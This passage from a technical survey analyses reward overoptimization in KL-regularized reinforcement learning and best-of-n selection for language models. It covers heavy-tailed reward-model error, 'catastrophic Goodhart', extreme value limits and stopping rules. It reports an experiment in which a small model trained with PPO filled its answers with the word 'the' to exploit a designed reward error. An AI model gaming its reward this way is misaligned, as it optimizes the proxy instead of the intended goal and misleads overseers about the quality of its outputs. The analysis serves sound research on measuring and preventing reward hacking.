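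*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) obtains a similar result for many-step tasks. The learner is given the rewards but must estimate how actions change the environment's state, so its error is in the estimated long-run value of an action. Let H be the effective number of steps and N the number of samples for each state-action pair. The loss is at most about √(H³/N), and it falls to about λH³/N once the error in the estimated values drops below 1/λ. No algorithm does better in general, up to logarithmic factors. Liu also finds the constant for large N, which is λ/2 times a weighted variance of the estimated values, the many-step counterpart of (λ/2) Var*(X). In simulations of seven small problems with a million samples per pair, the measured loss agreed with this constant to within 2.1%.

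These theorems are about error that more data can remove, because Zhao and colleagues assume that the learner can fit the true reward. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences keeps some error however many comparisons it gets. Its loss levels off near (λ/2) Var*(X) if the remaining error X is small, but may level off much higher if X is large on a few outputs.

Rarely seen outputs cause problems even when the learner can represent the truth. A second analysis in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) considers data that the reference policy itself collected. When the KL penalty is weak and a state offers many actions that rarely appear in the data, a learner that uses its raw estimates without correction can lose a constant fraction of the largest attainable value. An algorithm that lowers its estimates for poorly sampled actions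 avoids this failure.

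## Limit theorems for KL-regularized optimization with light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

Small errors in the reward have little effect on the exponential tilt, but one output with a large enough error can ruin it, however rare that output is under π0. The tail of X describes how often a reward model makes very large errors. Kwa and colleagues prove six theorems about this tail, all for scores without an upper limit. The first four concern KL divergence. The other two use a simpler model of optimization, which keeps only outputs whose score reaches a threshold t.

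| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean | Another distribution of scores has a mean as high as one likes, at a KL divergence as small as one likes |
| 2 | Scores have a light tail | A limit on the divergence limits the mean, and the gain vanishes as the divergence does |
| 3 | As in 1, for a language model whose reward depends only on the finished text | Some policy has a mean score as high, and a divergence as small, as one likes |
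| 4 | V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit | The mean true reward of the KL-regularized optimum goes to infinity with λ |
| 5 | V and X are independent, X is heavy-tailed, and V has a clearly lighter tail | The mean of V among outputs scoring at least t returns to E[V] as t grows |
| 6 | V and X are independent, the tail of X is lighter than any exponential, and V has no upper limit | The mean of V among outputs scoring above t goes to infinity |

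The formal statement of Theorem 4 omits the independence assumption, but the paper's discussion requires it, and an example below shows that the theorem is false without it.

### High scores at almost no divergence

The proof of Theorem 1 constructs the new distribution directly. Suppose the mean score is zero, fix a number c, and choose a large threshold t. Multiply the probabilities of all scores above t by one constant so that they add up to c/t, and shrink the rest to make room. Every score in the raised group exceeds t, so the group adds at least (c/t) × t = c to the mean. The other scores keep almost all their probability and contribute about what they did before. With p for the original probability of a score above t, the divergence is

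KL = (1 − c/t) log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − p)] + (c/t) log[(c/t)/p].

The first term vanishes as t grows. The second is at most (c/t) log(1/p), so the result depends on how fast log(1/p) grows. Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero while the gain stays at least c.

For the power law P(U > x) = x^(−3), with x above 1, the mean is 1.5, and the construction with c = 10 raises it to 16.5. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000, 0.0024 nats at t = 100,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. In the last case, the new distribution differs noticeably from the original in only one output in 100,000.

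A light tail makes the same move expensive. If P(U > x) = e^(−x), then log(1/p) equals t, and the cost approaches c nats however large t is. For a normal distribution log(1/p) is about t²/2, so the cost grows with t and reaching further out only makes matters worse. Theorem 2 turns this into a general limit. A short way to prove it is the entropy inequality that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses for normal rewards. For every s > 0,

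E_π[U] − E[U] ≤ (1/s) {KL(π‖π0) + log E[exp(s(U − E[U]))]}.

With a light tail, the last expectation is finite for some s, so the inequality bounds the gain. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s gives a bound of σ√(2KL). With a heavy tail, the expectation is infinite for every s, and the inequality gives no bound. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trace the failure of KL bounds to the same infinite expectation and penalize Rényi divergence instead. They also describe a procedure that keeps the highest of n draws with probability c/log n and otherwise keeps a random one. Its KL divergence never exceeds c nats, but if P(U > x) = exp(−√x), the mean score grows at least in proportion to log n.

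Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models by multiplying the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on the text's score. The divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is therefore the same for texts as for their scores. A language model can produce any distribution over texts by giving each next token its conditional probability under that distribution.

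Suppose the true reward V is light-tailed and the error X makes the score U heavy-tailed. By Theorem 3, there are policies whose mean score goes to infinity while their divergence goes to zero, and by Theorem 2, their mean true reward ends up no higher than that of π0. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result does not require V and X to be independent. The name overstates the result, because if V is light-tailed in both directions, the true reward only returns to its level before optimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that preceded the paper, adds that if V is heavy-tailed, nothing is guaranteed, and the true reward could even fall without limit.

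### Error independent of the true reward

If V and X are independent, the tilt factorizes, so the error adds to its divergence without lowering the true reward at a given λ. When both are normal, the mean true reward rises by λ Var(V) at a divergence of λ² (Var(V) + Var(X))/2 nats, and eliminating λ gives

E_λ[V] − E[V] = ρ σ_V √(2KL),

where σ_V is the standard deviation of V and ρ is the correlation between U and V under π0. A perfect reward model has ρ = 1 and attains the bound of the previous subsection. If the error varies as much as the true reward, ρ is 0.71, and a developer gets 71% of the possible gain at a given divergence. True reward grows with the square root of the divergence and never turns down.

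Theorem 4 extends the no-downturn result to other light-tailed distributions, but its printed proof is circular. The proof splits the outputs at their median score and derives a lower bound that contains the limit it is meant to prove. The factorization gives a valid proof under the stronger assumption that E[exp(λV)] and E[exp(λX)] are finite for every λ. The mean of V then rises to the top of V's range as λ grows.

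The paper's definition of light tails guarantees finite expectations only for small λ. Suppose the true reward V is standard normal and the error X is exponential, with P(X > x) = e^(−x). The tilt then exists only for λ below 1, and its mean true reward is λ. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the mean error from 10 to 100 and the divergence from 7.1 to 95 nats. For λ ≥ 1, the objective has no maximum. The true reward therefore levels off at 1, so Theorem 4 as stated is false for exponential error, although it holds for normal or bounded error.

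Selection by a threshold behaves similarly. Among outputs that score above t, those with true reward v get a weight proportional to P(X > t − v), the probability that the error is large enough to bring the score above t. If X is standard normal and t = 10, an output with V = 1 gets about 15,000 times the weight of one with V = 0, because an error above 9 is that much more likely than an error above 10. If X follows the power law above, the ratio is 1.37 at t = 10 and 1.003 at t = 1,000. In the power-law case, a very high score therefore gives almost no information about the true reward, so the mean of V in Theorem 5 returns to E[V] as t grows.

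The full proof of Theorem 5 also has to rule out scores that reach t through a large V, or through a moderately large V and X together. Ruling out the first requires the tail of V to be lighter than that of X by a factor of more than t. Ruling out the second requires X to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail, meaning that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Theorem 6 needs fewer assumptions. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, then outputs with V above any level c + 1 eventually outweigh those with V below c, whatever the tail of V looks like. Exponential error fails this condition and again gives an intermediate result. With V standard normal, the mean true reward above the threshold tends to 1, the same limit as under the tilt. In a simulation with independent error, Kwa and colleagues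 found similar patterns for best-of-n.

### What an optimizer would do with a heavy tail

Theorems 1 and 3 show only that certain policies exist, not that training ends up at one. For a strictly heavy-tailed score, E[exp(λU)] is infinite at every positive λ, so the exponential tilt cannot be normalized and the KL-regularized objective has no maximum. The policies with tiny divergence are just one of many families that improve without limit. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both go to infinity, in which case the true reward might grow too.

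Real reward models have a highest score, so the tilt always exists, and any error with an upper bound is formally light-tailed. But bounded error can still produce a large divergence with little gain in true reward. Let V be standard normal and let X follow the power law x^(−3) up to some maximum, independently of V. At λ = 0.1, the tilt raises the mean true reward by 0.1 whatever the maximum is. If the maximum is 100, the divergence is about 0.09 nats. If it is 200, the divergence is about 14.5 nats, and 91% of the outputs have errors above 100, although such outputs have a total probability of less than one in a million under π0. A perfect reward model could have raised the mean true reward by 5.4 with the same 14.5 nats of divergence.

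In this example the true reward still rises with λ, as the factorization implies, but a policy with a limit on its divergence will reach that limit by increasing error, long before the true reward has moved much. Developers often adjust the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target, and Kwa and colleagues conjecture that the true reward then stays close to its reference level. They imagine a policy that can change the quality of its answers, the frequency of answers with extreme error, and the size of that error. Once the errors are large, giving up some quality lowers the proxy reward less than making the extreme answers rarer. The calculation above supports the conjecture for bounded scores, but the theorems do not imply it for unbounded scores, because extreme error can then add almost nothing to the divergence. A policy could use nearly all of the permitted divergence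 to change quality and still reach any mean score.

Training may not find these extreme outputs, because reinforcement learning learns only from the outputs it samples. Under the power law above, a score over 1,000 turns up once in a billion reference draws, so a run might never sample one unless smaller errors lead there step by step. Kwa and colleagues built a case in which they do. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used a reward model as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" occurred. The penalty was adjusted automatically towards a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed one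 billion.

The experiment shows that a divergence target does not by itself keep PPO away from extreme error. Because the researchers designed the error themselves, the experiment provides little evidence about how often real reward models make extreme error so easy to reach. They also note that clipping the reward would have prevented the outcome. But clipping has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. In their example, it would make a stock-trading agent disregard huge gains and losses.

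A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that a policy can learn to produce extreme outputs only if some of them occur in training, and that rewards that large should be trivial to catch as outliers. The reply partly agreed, and changed a claim that such a policy could be impossible to tell from the reference policy to one that this could be difficult. It also shifted the concern to future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect. For present-day training, where developers can record every reward, the objection seems right about rare and enormous errors, but it is weaker for errors only moderately larger than normal scores.

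### Error that depends on the true reward

Theorems 4 to 6 all assume independence, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. Correlation alone, however, does not change the picture much. Let V and X be jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. The conditional-mean curve is then a straight line,

m(u) = u (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Any procedure that reweights outputs by their score therefore changes the mean true reward by a fixed multiple of the change in mean proxy reward. As mean proxy reward increases, mean true reward rises if c is greater than −a and falls if c is less than −a, so it never rises and then falls in a jointly normal model. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each one-point increase in mean proxy reward lowers mean true reward by a quarter of a point.

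Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove the corresponding limit for thresholds. When the true reward varies more than the error, the mean of V among outputs scoring above u grows like m(u), whatever the covariance. They also find that the correlation between V and U within this group shrinks in proportion to 1/u. The ranking among the highest scorers therefore becomes nearly uninformative even though their average quality keeps improving, a combination they call benign.

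The case c = 0 is the formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives for regressional Goodhart:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

The formula is exact when V and the independent error are both normal, and approximate when the error is small and bounded. In the paper's experiments, true reward rose and then fell. This can't happen under the formula, so the reward models must have had some other kind of error.

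That error need not be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which it is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The mean of V among outputs scoring above a high threshold tends to 1, not to 0 as they state. Very high scores come almost entirely from outputs with V between −1 and 1, and those with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold. The example still shows that the mean of V can stay bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were independent of V.

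A small change produces the limit they had in mind. Let the variance of the error be 4/(1 + V²), so that the scores are noisiest for outputs of average quality and become more accurate towards both extremes. The exponential tilt then gives these mean true rewards:

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

This is overoptimization with no heavy tail and no bias at any level of true reward. Strong optimization favors the answers with the highest scores, and these are average answers because their scores are the noisiest. If the reward model were less accurate on excellent answers, so that the error variance was 4 everywhere, strong optimization would work better and the mean true reward would equal λ. The success described in Theorem 4 therefore depends on the best outputs getting large positive errors as often as the others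 do.

A heavy-tailed error can also do more damage when it depends on the true reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* separates a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Theorem 5 describes the weak form in the limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, with a true reward that is exponential with mean 1 and an error that tends to be larger when the true reward is smaller. The error follows a power law, P(X > x) = (η/x)^(b−1) for x above η. As the threshold u grows, the mean true reward of the selected outputs approaches (η/u)^(b−1) and so falls toward zero, the worst possible value. With η = 1 and b = 3, it is about 0.0001 at a threshold of 100, compared with 1 for the reference policy. A lighter tail (a larger b) makes the true reward fall faster, the reverse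 of what the independent case would suggest, because under their coupling a large error is stronger evidence that the true reward is close to zero when large errors are rarer.

Kwa and colleagues favor dependence as the explanation for overoptimization in earlier experiments, partly because the open reward models they measured looked light-tailed. But they allow that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails. The theorems don't show which explanation is right, since either dependence or heavy tails is enough to bring true reward back down.

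### A proxy equal to the expected true reward

When we choose the option with the highest estimate, its true value tends to be lower than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and proposed adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods to correct it.

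The remedy works for any amount of optimization. Let D be the data available to the reward model, and let the proxy be the posterior mean of the true reward, U(y) = E[V(y) | D]. A policy that uses only D and independent randomness chooses y with some probability π(y | D), so

E_π[V] = E[Σ π(y | D) E[V(y) | D]] = E_π[U].

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses this identity in a proof that assumes the set of answers available for a prompt carries no information about their rewards. True and proxy reward are then equal on average under the tilt, best-of-n and argmax. No other use of the same data has a higher expected true reward than argmax.

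The adjustment shrinks uncertain scores towards the prior mean. If true rewards are standard normal and a raw score has independent normal error with variance s², the posterior mean is the raw score divided by 1 + s². This corrects the expected rewards without changing the ranking when s² is the same for every output, but the ranking can change when s² varies. For example, a raw score of 3 with error variance 4 becomes 0.6, and a raw score of 2 with error variance 0.25 becomes 1.6, so argmax switches from the first output to the second.

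The posterior mean's error averages zero at every score, whereas the error in the earlier example averaged zero at every level of true reward, which offers no protection. With error variance 4/(1 + V²), reference outputs that score 10 have an average true reward of only 0.11, while those that score 2 average 0.71. A proxy calibrated to these averages would reverse the order of the two groups. Calibration also rules out the premise of catastrophic Goodhart. When the proxy U is a posterior mean of the true reward V, Jensen's inequality implies that E[exp(λU)] is at most E[exp(λV)], so the proxy cannot have a heavy upper tail unless the true reward has one.

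The guarantee assumes a correct prior and holds on average over everything the data leave uncertain, so argmax may still choose badly for a particular set of true rewards. Calibration checked only on reference outputs is weaker than a posterior mean for each output. If m(u) = u under π0, every procedure that reweights outputs by score alone is safe on average, but this does not extend to a training run that favors some kinds of output over others with the same score. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training provides neither this calibration nor posterior means, and it does not shrink a score to account for having few comparisons.

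## Theorems on best-of-n

The limits of best-of-n depend on how the highest score in a sample behaves as the sample grows, so they require different mathematics from the limits of the exponential tilt.

### Correct answers against incorrect ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies tasks such as mathematics problems, where an answer is either correct (V = 1) or incorrect (V = 0). The mean true reward of best-of-n is then its accuracy, the probability that it returns a correct answer. If a single draw is correct with probability p, then about np of n draws are correct and n(1 − p) are incorrect. Best-of-n succeeds exactly when the highest-scored correct answer scores higher than the highest-scored incorrect one. A perfect selector would fail only if no draw were correct. With p = 0.3, that happens 2.8%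 of the time at n = 10 and practically never at n = 100. Selection by a learned reward can fail however many correct answers the sample contains, because extra draws also raise the highest score among the incorrect answers.

Extreme value theory describes the maximum M of a large number m of independent draws. If the distribution of (M − b(m))/a(m) settles down as m grows, for suitable numbers a(m) and b(m), it approaches one of three distributions: the Gumbel for normal and similar tails, the Fréchet for power laws, or the Weibull for many variables with an upper limit. For normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ, b(m) is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). The maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, and that of a million averages 4.86. Raising μ adds a fixed amount to the maximum, but raising σ adds an amount that grows with m, so in very large samples the spread matters more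 than the mean.

With two draws, selection affects accuracy only if exactly one is correct. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 therefore changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2w − 1), where p is the probability that a single draw is correct and w is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Combining this change with the large-n limit gives four phases.

| Is w above 1/2? | Which maximum wins at large n? | Typical path of accuracy |
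|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises toward 1 |
| No | Correct | Falls at first, then rises toward 1 |
| Yes | Incorrect | Rises at first, then falls toward 0 |
| No | Incorrect | Falls toward 0 |

Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. As n grows, accuracy rises at first if μc > μw and eventually falls toward zero if σw > σc. A reward model can meet both conditions and still do well on an ordinary test. For example, if μc − μw = 1, σc = 1 and σw = 1.25, it ranks the correct answer higher in 73% of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

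Even when accuracy approaches 1 as n grows, it does so much more slowly than under a perfect selector. If σc = rσw with r > 1, the failure rate shrinks as n^(−(r² − 1)), apart from factors that change more slowly than any power of n. If σc = σw and μc > μw, the failure rate shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

In a third, critical case, accuracy settles between 0 and 1. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of the true reward routinely produces this case. Yano and colleagues expect it to be very rare, because two normal distributions produce it only if they are identical. Suppose incorrect answers score X and correct answers score 1 + X, where X follows a power law. Correct and incorrect answers are then almost equally likely to exceed a high enough threshold, so accuracy returns to p. This is the best-of-n version of Theorem 5. With exponential error, P(X > x) = e^(−x), a correct answer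 is e times as likely as an incorrect one to exceed any high threshold, and accuracy tends to 54% for p = 0.3.

A heavy tail in the overall distribution of scores is therefore not enough to predict failure, because best-of-n keeps improving if the tail comes from correct answers.

### When more draws start to hurt

For the phase in which accuracy rises and then falls, Yano and colleagues estimate the sample size at which the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one. Setting μc + σc√(2 log n) equal to μw + σw√(2 log n) gives

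n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 3,000 for a spread gap of 0.25 and about 7 for a spread gap of 0.5. The formula is very sensitive to its inputs. Changing the spread gap from 0.25 to 0.2 raises n* to about 270,000, and changing it to 0.3 lowers n* to about 260.

The paper describes n* as an approximate crossover and not as the n with the highest accuracy. The two can be far apart. Accuracy starts to fall once extra draws mostly replace the winner with a less reliable one, and this happens well before the two maxima are level. The conditional-mean curve shows where. Here m(u) is the fraction of answers with score u that are correct, and for these normal distributions it peaks at

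u = μw + (μc − μw) σw² / (σw² − σc²).

With μw = 0, μc = 1, σc = 1, σw = 1.25 and p = 0.3, the share of correct answers peaks at 57%, at a score of u = 2.78. About 2% of draws score higher than that, so around 50 draws are enough to reach it. Best-of-n accuracy, computed by numerical integration, is highest at 30 to 50 draws, where it is about 55%. It drops to 43% at n* and returns to the single-draw rate of 30% at around 50,000 draws. With a spread gap of 0.5, accuracy peaks near n = 6, so n* = 7 is a good guide in that case.

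Yano and colleagues also simulated normal scores with p between 0.05 and 0.5, and the accuracy curves had the predicted shapes in all four phases. They report that n* agreed well with the best n, but the calculation above suggests that this agreement depends on the parameters and is likely to fail when n* is large.

### Real scores and a stopping rule

Yano and colleagues ran a test on real scores, using a public dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. They scored the answers with six open reward models and estimated best-of-n accuracy by repeatedly drawing n of the stored answers.

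They report the means and variances of each reward model's scores for three pairings of a benchmark with a language model. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 cases, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. In a breakdown by problem, 71% of instances met both conditions for an eventual fall in accuracy. Yet for the four reward models with full results in the paper's appendix, accuracy averaged over all problems rose at every doubling of n from 32 to 8,192. With the weakest of the four, it rose from 31.5% to 34.3%.

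These findings are compatible because the conditions concern the limit of large n, which may be out of reach. Some of the reported variances are nearly equal. For example, one reward model gave correct and incorrect answers means of −0.78 and −5.2 and variances of 19 and 20, for which the formula gives an n* too large for any possible computation. Another had means of −2.8 and −4 and variances of 0.49 and 1.4, for which n* is about 22. These figures summarize whole benchmarks, so they only illustrate the range of n*. The normal model is also a rough fit. For four reward models of one family, a standard test accepted a normal distribution for the scores of incorrect answers in only 9% to 45% of cases.

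The stopping rule needs no labels. After each new draw, it fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops once the other component has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of draws made, but never before 32 draws. If incorrect answers have the higher mean, the rule mislabels the components and could then stop just before accuracy recovers. The conditions for this error held in 1.4% of instances.

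With a budget of 8,192 draws, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the draws for the four reward models and left overall accuracy almost unchanged or slightly higher. On the problems where accuracy fell with n, the rule gave higher accuracy than using the full budget but recovered only part of the loss. For one reward model, accuracy on these problems was 3.7% at the full budget and 7.9% with the rule, but stopping at 256 draws would have given 16.3%. The rule stops too late, as expected if n* often lies well beyond the peak. Estimating where m(u) peaks would be a better way to maximize accuracy, but it requires some answers with known correctness.

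### The same two groups under the exponential tilt

The two-group model can also be solved exactly for the tilt. For a normal score with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(λU) is exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2). The tilt therefore multiplies the odds of an incorrect answer, which start at (1 − p)/p, by

exp(−λ(μc − μw) + λ²(σw² − σc²)/2).

If μc > μw and σw > σc, the odds of an incorrect answer fall until λ = (μc − μw)/(σw² − σc²) and then rise without limit. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls under the same conditions as for best-of-n. The tilt moves each group's mean score from μ to μ + λσ² and leaves its spread unchanged, so the mean of the incorrect answers starts lower but rises faster. Accuracy peaks when the two means meet, which happens at the score where m(u) peaks.

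In the example with a spread gap of 0.25, the tilt's gain peaks at λ = 1.78 and falls to zero at twice that value. The table compares the two procedures at equal KL divergence from the reference policy.

| KL divergence (nats) | Tilt: λ | Tilt: accuracy | Best-of-n: n | Best-of-n: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| 2.1 | 1.78 | 51% | about 21 | 55% |
| 6.0 | 3 | 41% | about 1,130 | 47% |
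| 11.6 | 4 | 21% | about 290,000 | 22% |

Best-of-n does better at moderate strength because its winning scores lie closer together. Near its best n, they have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so most fall where m(u) is close to its peak. The tilt's scores keep a standard deviation of about 1.1, so more of them fall well above or below the peak, where fewer answers are correct. At 11.6 nats, the scores from both procedures are far past the peak, and the difference in performance almost disappears.

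In practice, λ is also easier to set too high than n. Raising λ from 1.78 to 4 is a small change to one number in a training run, but the corresponding increase in n multiplies the compute needed for every answer by more than 10,000.

### Heavy-tailed error and the cap of n

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with a continuous true reward. They drew the true reward V and the error X independently, added them to get the score, and recorded the winner's true reward for values of n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each value. V had a standard deviation of 2 and followed either a normal distribution or a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, whose tail is a power law with exponent 10. X was normal, lognormal, Student t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, or Lévy. All the errors except the Lévy had a standard deviation of 1, which gives a correlation of 0.89 between score and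 true reward.

With normal error, true reward rose throughout. Three heavy-tailed errors (the lognormal and both t distributions) were each paired with two distributions of V, and in five of these six cases true reward rose and then started to fall at an n of around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, with 5 degrees of freedom for the error and 10 for V, the paper puts the peak at around n = 100,000. That is beyond the largest n in the simulation, so the figure must be an extrapolation or a slip. With the Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, true reward never rose noticeably above that of a single draw.

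A high correlation on reference outputs therefore does not prevent the mean of V from declining within a few hundred draws. The decline also does not always continue as n grows. Theorem 5 does not apply when V has a t distribution and the error is lognormal, because the t distribution's power-law tail is eventually heavier than any lognormal tail. Extremely high scores then come mainly from high true reward again, so the mean of V must eventually rise without bound, but only at values of n too large for anyone to use.

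Heavy-tailed error can thus cancel the benefit of best-of-n, but it cannot inflate the score in the way it can under a KL budget. Zhang and colleagues assume that for some K and θ > 0 the scores satisfy

P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ).

A normal distribution has θ = 2, an exponential distribution has θ = 1, and distributions with θ below 1 are heavy-tailed. They prove that the mean score of best-of-n grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ). This bound would not hold in general with a smaller power of log n. If P(U > x) = exp(−√x), so that θ = 0.5, a single draw has a mean score of 2 and best-of-1000 has a mean score of 58. Their inequality for maxima gives an upper limit of 191 for the best-of-1000 mean.

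The reason is that best-of-n multiplies no output's probability by more than n, whereas a KL budget allows very large factors for outputs that remain rare. In the earlier power-law example, with P(U > x) = x^(−3), the policy that raised the mean score by 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats multiplied the probability of scores above one million by 10^13. Best-of-n would need at least 10^13 draws to do the same. Best-of-1000 has a divergence of 5.9 nats, and its mean score under this power law is only 13.5.

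Zhang and colleagues express the cap as a limit on Rényi divergences of order above 1, which penalize large factors more heavily than the KL divergence does. For best-of-n, each of these divergences is at most log n. From this they conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart when the scores satisfy the tail condition.

That conclusion holds for the score but does not carry over to the true reward. The theorem bounds the mean of the score U and does not involve the true reward V, so the selected sample could still be no better than a random draw. The theorem also does not cover any of the heavy-tailed errors in the simulation, because power laws and lognormal distributions violate its tail condition for every θ. Under a power law with exponent a above 1, the mean score of best-of-n grows like n^(1/a), which is faster than any power of log n but finite for every n.

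### How many times true reward can turn

In the two-group model with normal scores, accuracy changes direction at most once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues assert a much more general result in their Theorem 1, which states that if the true reward is bounded and non-negative, the mean true reward of best-of-n is either monotone in n or has exactly one turning point. They state the theorem for a class of procedures that also includes the exponential tilt.

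A simple example contradicts it. Let the scores of reference outputs be uniform between 0 and 1, and let m(u) be 1 for u between 0.90 and 0.99 and for u above 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. The outputs in the top 0.1% are good, those just below them are bad, and those in the next band down are good again. The mean true reward of best-of-n is then

0.99^n − 0.90^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

| n | 1 | 30 | 300 | 5,000 |
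|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.99 |

The curve peaks at n = 26, falls to a low of 0.30 at n = 255 and then climbs toward 1, so it has two turning points. The jumps in m are not essential, since slight smoothing barely changes the values.

The paper's appendix restates the theorem, adding only that the true reward must not be zero everywhere, which does not exclude this case. A corollary there predicts the shape of the curve from the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the score range. It requires smoothness near those ends, and the example meets this requirement because m is constant near 0 and 1. Both slopes are therefore zero, so the corollary allows only steady improvement or steady decline, but neither occurs.

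The error is in how Khalaf and colleagues use a classical result about integrals. For suitable families of distributions, the average of a fixed function of u changes sign, as n varies, at most as many times as the function changes sign in u. They apply this to the true reward multiplied by 1/n + log u. That function changes sign only once for each n, but it is not fixed because it depends on n, so the result does not apply.

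Integration by parts gives a version that does hold. If f(n) is the mean true reward of best-of-n and m is differentiable, then

f′(n) = ∫ u^n (−log u) m′(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The function (−log u) m′(u) does not depend on n and changes sign only where m changes direction. By the classical result, true reward therefore changes direction at most as many times in n as m does in u. If m rises and then falls, true reward under best-of-n has at most one peak. A similar argument gives the same result for the tilt. This explains the single peak in the two-group model, where m has one peak whenever σw > σc and μc > μw.

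The corrected statement depends on whether m has a single peak, which is a property of the reward model rather than of best-of-n. This has to be tested empirically, and a reward model with several kinds of error at different score levels could easily have more than one peak. The name "inevitability of reward hacking" also overstates the theorem, which even in its original wording allows true reward to improve forever.

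This matters when n is chosen from data. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm that searches for the n at which the slope of true reward is zero, on the grounds that there is only one. In the example, this search could return the local minimum at n = 255 instead of the peak at n = 26. A test that stopped at n = 300 would find the peak but would not show that accuracy later reaches 99%. The example is more worrying with good and bad reversed. True reward then falls from 0.91 to 0.27, recovers to 0.70 by n = 255 and then drops toward zero, so a developer who saw the recovery and kept adding draws would end up with almost all bad outputs.

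## Worst-case guarantees and penalties other than KL

A developer rarely knows the shape of the conditional-mean curve m(u). The average size of the error on reference outputs is easier to estimate, because people can carefully judge a sample and compare their judgments with the scores. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how much harm a given average error can do when nothing else about the error is known. Their answer involves a penalty other than KL divergence, and this penalty also links reward-proportional sampling to maximization.

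### Average error and coverage

Let ε² = E[X²] be the mean squared error of the reward model on reference outputs, and let g(y) = π(y)/π0(y) be the factor by which a policy π changes the probability of output y. The mean error under π is E[gX], and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|E_π[X]| ≤ √(C(π) ε²), where C(π) = E[g²].

C(π) is the coverage coefficient. It is 1 for π0 itself and 1/p for π0 conditioned on a set of outputs with total probability p, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. C(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, χ²(π‖π0) = E[(g − 1)²].

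Huang and colleagues measure loss as the gap in mean true reward between a good policy π*, the comparator, and whatever an algorithm produces from π0 and the proxy reward. They prove that no algorithm can always keep this loss below

(1/4) √(C(π*) ε²).

For any algorithm and any allowed coverage coefficient of at least 16, there is a true reward and a reward model with error ε for which the loss is this large. With ε = 0.05 and a coverage coefficient of 100, the unavoidable loss is 0.125.

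In this framework, a large worst-case loss can come from missing a possible improvement over π0, even if optimization makes outputs no worse. Suppose a reward model gives every output the same score, while a hidden group with probability 1/C is better than the rest by ε√C. The mean squared error is then ε². A comparator that produces only the hidden group gains almost ε√C over π0, but the scores don't show which outputs are in that group. An algorithm that returns a reference output misses this gain but does no harm.

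### Best-of-n against the worst possible error

If both rewards lie between 0 and R, and n is at least a constant times C log(R/ε), the loss of best-of-n is, up to a constant factor, at most

R C log(R/ε)/n + √(n ε²).

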